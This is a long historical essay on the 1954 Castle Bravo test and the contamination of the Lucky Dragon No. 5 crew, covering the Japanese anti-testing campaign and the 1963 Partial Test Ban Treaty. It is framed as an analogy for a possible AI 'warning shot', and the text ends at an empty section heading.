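# The Lucky Dragon No. 5 Incident, the Nuclear Test Ban and the Idea of an AI Warning Shot

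## The Bravo test, the crew of the Lucky Dragon, and what "warning shot" means

On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands contaminated a Japanese tuna boat, the Daigo Fukuryū Maru (Lucky Dragon No. 5). Radioactive ash fell on the boat for about five hours, and all 23 men aboard became ill. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died on 23 September. The test, code-named Castle Bravo, also exposed about 665 Marshall Islanders to fallout. Contaminated tuna caused a food scare in Japan, and a worldwide campaign against nuclear testing followed. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

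The incident is relevant to a current argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to ignore the technology's worst dangers until a smaller disaster, which they call a "warning shot", makes those dangers believable. Whether the Lucky Dragon incident was one depends on what happened to the boat and what the term means.

### How Bravo made its fallout

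The United States had already tested a thermonuclear device before Bravo. Ivy Mike, a bulky experimental device fired in 1952, had a yield of 10.4 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). According to the historian Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, Bravo was new because it proved that a hydrogen bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15.

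A hydrogen bomb works in stages. A fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, explodes first, and its X-rays crush a separate charge of fusion fuel until light atoms join together. Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). The lithium supplies tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium:

- lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium
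- deuterium + tritium → helium-4 + fast neutron

The neutron from the fusion reaction can strike more lithium, and the cycle repeats. Only about 40 per cent of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to stay inert. Fast neutrons break it up too:

- lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

The larger part of the lithium, which the calculations had left out, also produced tritium and released a neutron each time. The extra tritium fed more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium packed around the fuel. The radioactive fragments of split uranium are what make a hydrogen bomb dirty.

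The height of the explosion determines where those fragments go. In a high air burst, they condense into very fine particles, which drift for weeks or longer and come down thinly over much of the globe. In an explosion at ground level, the fireball also takes in soil and rock, and the fragments condense onto grit that falls within hours. The Bravo device stood on an artificial extension of a small island, in effect on a coral reef under shallow water. The crater is 6,510 feet across and 250 feet deep, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (Pierce, 2024) quotes an estimate that the explosion vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water.

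The testers knew that how they fired a bomb affected its fallout. According to Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the task force fired four of the six shots in the series from barges, partly to reduce local fallout. It also considered dropping bombs from aircraft, which would have reduced fallout far more, but the drops would have been too inaccurate for the instruments to record much of the data the scientists wanted. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) wrongly describes the device as "air-dropped". The error matters here because an air burst would probably have spared the Lucky Dragon.

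Two common explanations for the disaster are the unexpected yield and a change in the wind. Wellerstein gives both, but Kunkle and Ristvet dispute them. Los Alamos had calculated before the test that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely, and the high-altitude winds differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees. A later 7-megaton shot in the same series produced a cloud of nearly the same height and width, so Kunkle and Ristvet judge that Bravo would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at its design yield. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency, but their conclusion does little to excuse the testers, since it means that a test that went to plan would have done much the same harm.

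Wellerstein notes that before Bravo, American teams in the Pacific generally mapped only the fallout that went upwind, which helps to explain why the harm surprised everyone else. Most of Ivy Mike's debris blew north over open sea, where nobody had set up instruments, so the resulting map made the fallout from a very dirty explosion look local.

### The voyage and the crew's illness

The Lucky Dragon left its home port of Yaizu on 22 January 1954 to fish near Midway. The fishing went badly and the crew lost much of their gear. In February the boat turned towards the Marshall Islands, at Kuboyama's urging and over the fishing master's objections.

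On the morning of the test, the Lucky Dragon was about 85 miles east of the explosion and roughly 25 miles outside the Danger Area that the United States had declared, by Kunkle and Ristvet's reckoning. ATOMICA (2006), the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's online encyclopaedia, gives its distance from Bikini as 160 kilometres (100 miles), and another published estimate puts it only 14 miles outside the zone. The zone was a poor guide to safety because, as Kunkle and Ristvet show, its purpose was to stop foreign powers from learning the yields of the bombs. Its patrols had orders to deal with intruders, but radar searches before the shot did not detect the boat, and the task force first learned of it from the press on 16 March.

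At about 3:40 a.m. Japanese time (a quarter to seven at Bikini), the men saw a huge red light in the west. They heard the explosion several minutes later, which fits the distance, since sound takes nearly seven minutes to travel 85 miles. White ash began to fall at about seven. *Clinical, especially Hematological Observations over the 20-Year Period on the Japanese Fisherman* (Kumatori, 1975) summarised two decades of work on the crew. In an earlier paper, Kumatori described ash so thick that the men left footprints in it on the deck and could not keep their eyes and mouths open. They tried to leave, but hauling in the lines took almost six hours. One man licked the ash to find out what it was, and another saved some in a pouch and hung it by a bunk.

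The ash was powdered coral, mostly in grains 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres across. It irradiated the men from their skin and hair, from the deck and cabins, and from inside their bodies after they breathed it in and swallowed it. The illness developed over weeks. According to *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor*, a medical case report on one of the crew, the men first lost their appetite and had nausea, vomiting and sore eyes. After three days their skin reddened and blistered, and after a week their hair began to fall out. They reached Yaizu on 14 March without having sent word of this ahead.

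By 28 March all 23 men were in hospital in Tokyo. *Medical Survey of Japanese Exposed to Fall-out Radiation in 1954* (Kumatori, Ishihara and colleagues, 1965) reports that their counts of white blood cells, which fight infection, were lowest four to eight weeks after the exposure. Five men had fewer than 2,000 per cubic millimetre, and one had 800. In the worst cases the bone marrow had almost stopped making blood cells. Ten years later the crew's white cell counts ranged from 4,200 to 9,400.

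The researchers estimated the doses by recreating the ash fall experimentally and reconstructing where each man had spent his time on the boat. Their estimates ranged from 170 to 700 roentgens (a unit of gamma-ray exposure) over the two weeks, with about half or more received on the first day. Men with higher doses had lower blood counts, which is good evidence that radiation caused the acute illness. Blood counts began to recover after the eighth week, and 22 men left hospital in May 1955.

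### What killed Kuboyama

Kuboyama developed jaundice in June, and by early September his doctors had given him at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma. He died on 23 September. The Japan Times' *Lucky Dragon victim's tissue may be in Japan* (2009) reports his dying wish: "Please make sure that I am the last victim of a nuclear bomb."

Japanese doctors and American officials agreed that his liver had failed, but the doctors attributed his death to radiation sickness and the officials attributed it to hepatitis from the transfusions.

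Ohashi, Hashimoto and colleagues (1955), in *Pathological Findings in the Fatal Case (the Late Mr. Kuboyama)*, made the medical case for radiation. At autopsy the liver was inflamed, slightly scarred and shrunken to 860 grams, well below normal for an adult. Doctors generally thought the liver was resistant to radiation because of evidence from external exposure, but Kuboyama had taken in radioactive dust for two weeks. A University of Tokyo laboratory found fission products in his liver tissue. Ohashi and colleagues did not rule out a virus from the transfusions, but suggested that radiation damage might have made him more vulnerable to infection or made the infection worse.

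*The Ambassador in Japan (Allison) to the Department of State* (Allison, 1954), a telegram sent the day after the death, began the American case. In it, the US ambassador passed on the findings of Lieutenant Colonel J. L. Hansen, a pathologist who had watched the autopsy. The bone marrow looked healthy, and a Geiger counter gave no significant reading from any organ. The liver disease had appeared ninety days after the first six transfusions, a pattern Hansen thought characteristic of serum hepatitis, which spreads through blood. John Bugher, the chief medical official of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American nuclear weapons, added that his doctors had cared for nearly 300 exposed Marshall Islanders and American servicemen without transfusions, and none of these patients had developed jaundice.

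Neither case is conclusive. The islanders had mostly received smaller doses than the fishermen, so they are an imperfect control group. The Geiger readings prove little, because most of the radioactivity a man swallowed in March would have decayed by September. Kumatori's estimates give each side some support. *The Annual Examinations*, an account of a committee's visit to Tokyo in 1972, identifies the radio operator as case 14, whose estimated total was 510 to 590 roentgens. At least one shipmate received a clearly higher total and lived, but case 14 had the highest first-day dose on the boat. Kumatori told the committee that he could not say whether radiation or something else had killed the man.

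Later evidence has strengthened the hepatitis explanation. Japan Focus' *Yellow Blood* (2014) describes how transfusions infected the crew with hepatitis C, a virus unknown to medicine in 1954, and reports that more than half of the survivors had died of the resulting liver disease by 2004. A press report that Kunkle and Ristvet cite gives a lower count of eight deaths from liver disease by 2001. The Japanese government accepted the connection in at least four cases. The Japan Times' *Kin of four seamen exposed to U.S. H-bomb test win benefits* (2006) reports payments to the families of men who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions for radiation illness. This evidence shows that the blood supply was dangerous, but it does not identify the virus that killed Kuboyama in six months, when his shipmates' infections took decades.

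Most likely, a virus from a transfusion destroyed the liver of a man already weakened by radiation. The clearest statement of what this implies is in an internal American memo, *Cause of Death* (Bugher, 1955). Bugher wrote that the hepatitis was not itself a radiation injury and had most likely come from the transfusions. But he also wrote that without the accident the patient "would probably be alive today", and he declined to argue that the earlier illness had played no part. On that view, the test at Bikini led to the man's death, and the dispute is about the immediate cause.

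A final answer is unlikely. In 2009 Hiroshima University announced that it held tissue samples believed to be Kuboyama's. *Tissue specimens of Aikichi Kuboyama show signs of deterioration* (Tokai, 2009) reported that the samples had decayed and that the slides stored with them probably did not come from the liver.

In 1954 the public heard little about the medical argument. The State Department agreed with its Tokyo embassy that publishing Hansen's findings would provoke a serious reaction in Japan, and it expressed only sympathy. TIME's *The Atom* (1954) told American readers that the H-bomb had "claimed its first victim".

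### What counts as a warning shot

People use "warning shot" and several related terms loosely. The research group AI Impacts collected their definitions in *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), and whether the Lucky Dragon incident counts as a warning shot depends on how those definitions differ.

Under the strictest definition on the list, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin) by making people more worried about future catastrophes. The Lucky Dragon incident doesn't qualify, because it wasn't a global catastrophe. Bravo gravely harmed a few hundred people, and the worst harm was confined to a few atolls and one boat. The strict definition also makes it harder to learn from history. It counts only events that reduced the risk, so it excludes disasters that changed nothing and makes it true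 by definition that warning shots work.

A "warning sign" is any event that increases concern about some existential risk, whether or not the event is a catastrophe. The Lucky Dragon incident fits this definition only to the extent that people who feared fallout also came to fear nuclear war, because the existential risk from hydrogen bombs comes from nuclear war and the ash on the boat came from a peacetime test. Wellerstein thinks many did: once maps of Bravo's fallout were public, people began to lay the same pattern over maps of the eastern United States.

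"Fire alarm" is a narrower term for an event that creates common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. An alarm in a building tells each person about the fire and also lets them know that everyone else has heard, so nobody feels foolish for getting up. The Lucky Dragon incident may have had this effect in Japan, but it did not in Washington, where the government kept testing for more than four years.

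In the study of protest, a "trigger event" is a shocking, widely reported incident that makes a social problem vivid and draws people into protest. The Lucky Dragon fits this definition better than any other, because it involved a named victim, photographs, and fallout that landed on men at work. But a trigger event need not point to a larger danger ahead, since the term covers any social problem, including one that is already doing all the harm it ever will.

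The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared historical disasters with possible AI incidents, uses "warning shot" much more broadly, for any event that draws the attention of policymakers and the public to extreme future risks. The event may do harm, reveal a potential harm or demonstrate a new capability. Bravo did all three, since it sickened the crew, showed how far fallout could travel and led the United States to admit that it could build multi-megaton weapons.

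This broad sense, with one limit added, is the useful one: a warning shot is an event, short of the final catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger believable to the public and to governments. It admits the Lucky Dragon and leaves open whether the warning did any good. The hope that AI might follow the same course rests on an argument in four steps:

1. The Lucky Dragon incident made a hidden danger public.
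2. The public reaction grew into an organised demand to end nuclear testing.
3. That demand helped to produce the treaty of 1963.
4. An incident involving AI could work in the same way.

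## How contaminated fish became a worldwide campaign against nuclear tests

The Lucky Dragon returned to Yaizu with 23 sick men, more than nine tons of fish and some of the ash that had fallen on its deck. Japanese doctors and scientists could examine all three without American permission, which is largely why a secret test became a public scandal. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun broke the story on 16 March 1954, two days after the boat docked. By the end of the year, more than 20 million people in Japan had signed petitions against the bomb, and the argument over testing had spread well beyond the country.

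### How Japanese scientists identified the ash

The scandal depended on attribution, which means tracing a harm to its cause convincingly enough that denial fails. Fallout is easier to trace than most pollutants because a portable instrument can detect it. Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026) describes how Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, took a radiation meter to the city's fish market after part of the catch arrived there. An ordinary fish gave 20 or 30 counts per minute, the normal background level. Tuna from the boat gave as many as 2,000, and one reading reached 60,000. Nishiwaki took the night train to Yaizu and found that the boat and the crew were radioactive too.

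A radiation meter could show that the ash was radioactive but not what it contained, so chemists in Kenjirō Kimura's laboratory at the University of Tokyo worked day and night to identify the substances in it. Within about a month they had found 27 radioactive ones, according to *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments* (Okuaki, 2019). These included strontium-89, yttrium-90 and cerium-141, which are typical products of splitting uranium. The chemists hoped the results would help the crew's doctors, since each element tends to settle in particular parts of the body.

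Nishiwaki had asked the Atomic Energy Commission for the same information and never got a reply. The AEC kept the composition secret because the ash held clues to the bomb's design. The most important was uranium-237, an isotope with a half-life of about a week. It forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of ordinary uranium:

- uranium-238 + fast neutron → uranium-237 + 2 neutrons

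Few neutrons from fission have enough energy to turn ordinary uranium into uranium-237, but the neutrons from fusing deuterium and tritium do. A large amount of uranium-237 therefore shows that fusion took place next to a lot of ordinary uranium. Most of Bravo's fallout came from that ordinary uranium.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had resigned from the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, worked this out after Nishiwaki gave him the Japanese data later in 1954. He described Bravo in print as a "fission-fusion-fission bomb". Advocates of the hydrogen bomb had presented it as cleaner than the bombs dropped on Japan, but Rotblat concluded that it was very dirty.

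The AEC had a military reason for secrecy, since the Soviet Union had not yet tested a bomb of this type. But once the ash was in Yaizu, anyone with a sample and a good laboratory could analyse it. The secrecy mainly delayed the doctors, and it made the AEC look as if it had something worse to hide. Some people in Japan speculated that the Americans had built a weapon designed to spread radiation.

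### The official denials

On 31 March the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, just back from the Pacific, gave the official account. In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954) he acknowledged that the yield was about double the estimate but disputed almost everything the Japanese had reported.

He placed the boat "well within the danger area" because the skipper had reportedly heard the explosion six minutes after the flash. But a six-minute delay would put the boat outside the area. Sound travels about 77 miles in that time, and the edge of the area was about 73 miles from the explosion, based on the Distillations figures that place the boat about 87 miles from the explosion and 14 miles outside the area.

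Strauss attributed the men's burns to the chemical action of the coral. Strongly heated coral does turn into quicklime, which can burn damp skin, but lime does not damage bone marrow. He also found it reassuring that the men's blood counts resembled those of American weather observers exposed on a nearby atoll, but the crew's white cell counts were then only entering their lowest period.

The Americans were judging patients they had not properly examined, because Japanese doctors had refused them full access. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles (1954), cabled the Tokyo embassy that the refusal gave some grounds for thinking the Japanese "have something to hide". Distillations recounts that Strauss privately told officials the boat might be a "Red spy outfit" and had the CIA look into it. The two governments suspected each other of concealment, and both were withholding something the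 other needed.

The AEC damaged its credibility most by denying that radioactivity had made the ocean unsafe. Strauss said that the only contaminated fish were those in the Lucky Dragon's open hold, and that any radioactivity in the currents would be harmless within a few miles and undetectable within 500. According to the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, cited by Okuaki, the AEC knew contamination was possible but had too little data to tell whether it had occurred, and declared the ocean safe to calm the public.

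Japan's Fisheries Agency sent the Shunkotsu Maru towards the Marshall Islands in mid-May with 22 scientists aboard to investigate. By the time they returned on 4 July, they had measured more than 7,000 counts per minute per litre in seawater 350 miles from the test site, and lower but still significant levels much farther away. They also found that plankton took up the radioactive material, small fish ate the plankton, and tuna ate the small fish. If the material becomes more concentrated at each step, a large fish can become radioactive even in water that contains fairly little of it. The AEC had not allowed for this in its assurances.

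### The tuna scare

By the time anyone in Yaizu understood the danger, dealers had sent the catch to other cities and sold hundreds of pounds of it. Nobody can see or taste radioactivity in a fish, so shoppers stopped buying fish of any kind. Fishmongers put up signs promising that they sold no radioactive tuna. Reports that the emperor had given up seafood added to the fear. Time's *The Ashes of Death* reported that shops had sold out of Geiger counters.

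American officials added to the alarm while trying to contain it. Canned tuna was a major Japanese export to the United States, and the US Food and Drug Administration began checking imports against a limit of 100 counts per minute. Okuaki describes the anger in Japan, where people heard that the fish was safe and then saw a scientist from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) order checks on tuna bound for American shops. The Japanese health ministry adopted the same limit at the AEC's suggestion and told crews to dump any fish that exceeded it.

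More American tests followed until mid-May, and boats kept bringing in radioactive fish. By the end of June, hundreds of vessels had set off radiation counters and the authorities had destroyed more than 400,000 pounds of tuna. By December the total destroyed was around a million pounds (450 tonnes), less than 1 per cent of the roughly 71,000 tons of fish that inspectors checked from 2,152 boats. The scare was far larger than the measured contamination because shoppers could not tell which fish were contaminated.

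All these counts depend on the limit, which was arbitrary and only a few times higher than background. American officials proposed raising it to 500. At the end of December the Japanese government accepted the higher figure, decided that fish therefore no longer needed checking, and ordered local authorities to stop. The market recovered, but Higuchi told Distillations that the contamination continued.

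### The two-million-dollar settlement

The governments agreed on compensation in the same weeks. The United States offered Japan two million dollars in diplomatic notes of 4 January 1955, whose full text is in McCool (1956), *Compensation to the Japanese Government*. Some accounts give $15.3 million, but the notes leave no doubt about the amount. The payment was "ex gratia", meaning a favour and not a debt, and was made "without reference to the question of legal liability". It covered medical costs and a consolation payment for each fisherman, and Japan could divide it as it saw fit. Japan accepted it in full settlement of all claims by the country and its citizens for injuries, losses or damage from the 1954 tests.

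The figure came from bargaining, not from an estimate of the damage. The American ambassador first suggested $500,000 to $1 million. Robertson's (1954) memorandum, *Bikini Compensation*, shows that Washington set a ceiling of $2 million in November and paid all of it because a weak Japanese government facing an election was unlikely to accept less. About three-quarters went to the tuna industry, and the fishermen received about $5,500 each.

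### The Suginami petition

The Japanese government had never objected to the tests themselves, so opposition had to come from outside the cabinet. On 9 April 1954 the foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, told an audience that included the American ambassador that Japan would not ask for the tests to stop and regarded them as indispensable to its own security.

In April, 500 fishmongers and sushi dealers met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market and began collecting signatures for a ban and for compensation. A month later, a group formed in Suginami, a ward of Tokyo whose housewives are popularly credited with starting the nationwide petition. Nishimoto (1995), in *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, calls that story historical lore. The chairman of the Tsukiji meeting, Kenichi Sugawara, ran a fish shop in Suginami and had been a labour organiser since before the war, when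 such work was illegal. After he and others appealed to the ward's assembly, it voted unanimously on 17 April for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests.

Housewives still played a large part. Many belonged to a reading group at the local community centre, whose director, Kaoru Yasui, was a professor of international law. In May he became chairman of a council that united the women with fishmongers, building workers and local politicians of several parties. Yasui refused to call the campaign a "peace movement", because the public associated that phrase with resistance to the American occupation. Some of the women already knew how to run a canvass because they had collected signatures for the Stockholm Appeal, an earlier international petition against atomic weapons. The women went door to door and totalled the results on an abacus.

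The number of signatures grew quickly:

| Date | Signatures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| June 1954 | 265,000 | Suginami, 68 per cent of the ward's population |
| September 1954 | 1 million | Hiroshima Prefecture, in a separate petition to the United Nations |
| December 1954 | More than 20 million | All Japan |
| Summer 1955 | 32.59 million | All Japan |

Sources differ mainly because they give signature totals for different dates and areas, though a few are less exact. *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* (Kulacki, 2020) dates the total of 20 million to the end of 1955. That is probably a year late, since Nishimoto and Mizukawa, in *Fundraising campaign "with everyone's support"*, both give December 1954. The final count equalled more than a third of Japan's population at the time.

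The shock of the event explains some of this growth, but the fishmongers had also lost their customers, and experienced organisers were ready to act. In *The opening of the nationwide movement against atomic and hydrogen bombs*, Ubuki (1982) found that the national parliament, local assemblies and established peace groups supported the campaign alongside ordinary citizens. The campaign soon demanded an end to nuclear weapons as well as to tests, a broad aim that Ubuki traces to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many Japanese had only recently learned the details of those bombings, because the occupation had censored them until 1952.

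The campaign already had a national council when Kuboyama died in September. In August 1955 it held a world conference in Hiroshima. The conference and its related events drew 5,000 people, including 52 from 14 other countries, according to the Chugoku Shimbun (2025).

### How the campaign spread abroad

The first major foreign response came too early to have been influenced by the petition. On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" under which the nuclear powers would stop testing at once, even if agreement on giving up the weapons took much longer. This separated testing from general disarmament, on which negotiations had made no progress, and gave protesters a demand that governments could meet without disarming. The Eisenhower administration briefly considered a halt and decided against it. Eisenhower complained to his National Security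 Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers, and warmongers".

Rotblat explained his analysis to the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who broadcast an appeal on the BBC at Christmas 1954 and then drafted a statement for scientists to sign. Albert Einstein agreed to sign it shortly before he died. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, published in July 1955, warned that hydrogen bombs put humanity's survival in doubt and urged governments to renounce war. Nishiwaki's data on the ash had led to Rotblat's deduction, which led to Russell's appeal. This is the clearest link between the boat and a warning about extinction, and the chemistry contributed more to it than the public outcry in Japan did.

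The Lucky Dragon's connection to later campaigns is looser. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, and in January 1958 he presented it to the United Nations with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. Activists in the United States founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), whose main aim was for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, began in 1958. By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested more hydrogen bombs, and scientists were worrying about strontium-90, a fission product that collects in bones and reaches children through milk. These groups might well have formed without the Lucky Dragon, but because of the events of 1954, the public already knew the word "fallout" and understood that it could get into food.

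### What American polls recorded

American opinion mattered more than most because the United States was doing much of the testing. In April 1957 Gallup asked whether the United States should agree to stop testing nuclear weapons if every other country, including Russia, agreed to do the same. Sixty-four per cent said it should, 28 per cent said it should not, and 8 per cent had no opinion, according to figures later compiled by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an American arms control alliance. The question applied only if every country agreed to stop, so someone could answer yes and still want American tests to continue until the Soviet Union agreed.

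In July 1963, a week before negotiators met in Moscow, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, by the pollster Louis Harris (1963), put support for the pact at 73%. The 1957 figure was nine points lower, but the two polls asked about different things, so the difference does not prove that support rose by that much. Harris also found that the strongest supporters feared where a continued arms race would lead, which is a different worry from contaminated food.

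Polls taken three and nine years after Bravo cannot isolate the Lucky Dragon's effect on opinion, but they fit a broader finding in *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral thesis that reviewed more than 500 opinion surveys. Graham found that the general public formed its views on nuclear matters from events in the news rather than from experts or politicians. The Lucky Dragon incident was such an event. But he also found that people knew about twice as much about nuclear weapons as about agreements to control them, so a frightening event does not by itself create informed support for a treaty.

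### The Marshall Islanders' petition

The Marshall Islanders received less attention than the fishermen, although the harm to them was greater. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders, ten times the number of the crew, and fallout reached hundreds more. People on Rongelap received about 175 rads before the evacuation. For gamma rays a rad is roughly equal to a roentgen, so their dose was similar to that of the least exposed fishermen. By 1974 almost a third of the exposed islanders had developed tumours, and thyroid cancer was unusually common among those who had been children in 1954.

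Strauss had visited the evacuees in March and told reporters that they appeared "well and happy". On 20 April Marshallese leaders, including Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools, sent the United Nations a petition with 111 signatures. It described burns, nausea, hair loss and lowered blood counts. The people of Rongelap had drunk contaminated water because nobody had told them not to. The leaders asked for the tests to stop immediately. If that was impossible, they asked the Americans to move people to safety before each explosion, teach them how to protect themselves and pay for what they lost.

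The United States governed the islands as a trust territory under United Nations supervision. Its reply, drafted in the State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954), expressed regret, praised the petitioners' restraint and declined to promise an end to testing. It also said there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their general health.

The petition then went to the Trusteeship Council, where the United States, Britain and France all had votes. India proposed that no more tests take place in the islands until the International Court of Justice had ruled on their legality. Gerig's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests* records that the council rejected the Indian and Soviet drafts and adopted one from Belgium, France and Britain by nine votes to three. The adopted text recommended precautions if the United States considered further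 tests necessary, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1954). The islanders repeated their request in March 1956, before a new series of tests, and an American *Draft Statement on Nuclear Tests in US Trust Territory* described stopping as "not yet possible". Testing in the islands continued until 1958.

Japanese protests did not stop the 1956 tests either, although the Japanese parliament had passed resolutions asking for a suspension. The islanders and the fishermen differed in who could see and publicise their injuries. The islanders' doctors worked for the government that had harmed them, and the research on their exposure was secret, with orders not to discuss it in case the public reacted badly. The first news of their burns came from a marine's letter home, and the AEC denied it. The fishermen sailed home to Japan, which was outside American control and had its own laboratories,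 newspapers and hospitals, and their cargo threatened the food of millions of people.

Being Japanese did not guarantee a crew public attention, however. Fujihara points out in *Tuna Fisheries and Thermonuclear Tests, 1954–1963* that fallout contaminated many other Japanese tuna boats and that very little is known about the men who worked on them. The public learned the names of the one crew that came home visibly ill, while the records of the other boats are mostly about their rejected fish.

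## Whether the incident led to the 1963 treaty, and what the treaty changed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August 1963, more than nine years after Bravo. Brookings attributes the treaty largely to concern about fallout from tests such as Bravo. At most, the Lucky Dragon incident was enough to bring about a treaty whatever else happened. It may have been necessary, so that there would have been no treaty without it, or it may only have been one of several causes.

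### From the first proposals to the Moscow talks

The three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Early proposals to stop testing failed. In May 1955 the Soviet Union suggested a ban as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases, which the United States could not accept. Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, but with conditions, including international inspections, that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, describe the proposals of the early 1950s as mostly propaganda.

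Serious bargaining began in 1958. On 31 March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if nobody else tested. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried through a last round of tests, and the moratorium and formal negotiations began that autumn.

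The moratorium lasted nearly three years. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending the chance of settling the remaining issues at a summit in Paris. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the trouble in the talks to doubts about detection, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to beat the other in winning public support.

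On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again. After the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. The General Assembly urged Moscow not to carry out a planned 50-megaton test, but the test went ahead on 30 October, with more than three times the yield of Bravo. American atmospheric tests resumed in April 1962. That year the four nuclear powers (France had joined them in 1960) carried out a record 178 tests.

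The Lucky Dragon incident was not sufficient to bring about the 1963 treaty. In 1962, eight years after the incident, governments were testing more nuclear weapons than ever, despite petitions and campaigns against testing.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that he could accept some inspections, but by the spring the two sides had deadlocked over how many. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he proposed a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met on 15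 July and finished the text in ten days. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

A nuclear explosion in the open air can be detected from far away because its pressure wave reaches distant instruments and the wind carries its debris across borders. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors registered the first explosion almost at once. A contained underground explosion produces little more than a tremor, and the tremor from a small one is hard to tell from a small earthquake. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an account by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), attributed the failure to ban all tests in 1963 to this problem. The Americans thought they needed to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year, while the Soviet Union held that each country's own instruments were good enough.

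An American mistake made underground tests seem harder to tell apart from earthquakes than they were. After a series of underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that far more earthquakes would resemble explosions than the Geneva scientists had assumed. The United States presented this finding in January 1959, weeks into the negotiations, and Soviet diplomats dismissed it as a diversion. They were right to challenge the numbers, because the analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. Meanwhile, the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, argued that a country could cheat by muffling the tremor from an underground explosion.

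In the end, the dispute was over how many inspections to allow each year. In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20, reasoning that this would cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If a country hid five tests among 100 tremors and inspectors picked 20 sites at random, they would have about a two in three chance of visiting at least one test site. With three inspections, the most the Soviet Union would accept, the chance falls to about one in seven. In practice, intelligence would have helped inspectors choose sites, and by 1962 better research had shown that there were fewer confusing tremors than officials had thought, so a smaller quota could deter as well as a larger one.

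By January 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to between eight and ten inspections, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. Khrushchev would not go above three. He believed that an American diplomat, Arthur Dean, had already offered between two and four, which Dean denied. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

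Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. At the first meeting in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections.

A ban limited to tests in the air, in space and under water needed no inspectors. The United States and Britain had offered versions of it in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused each time. In November 1961 the Soviets proposed their own version, which added an indefinite halt to underground tests without inspections, and the West refused it. The treaty's central idea was therefore four years old when Khrushchev adopted it. An explanation of the treaty has to account for his change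 of mind as well as the long public argument about testing.

### What moved the governments

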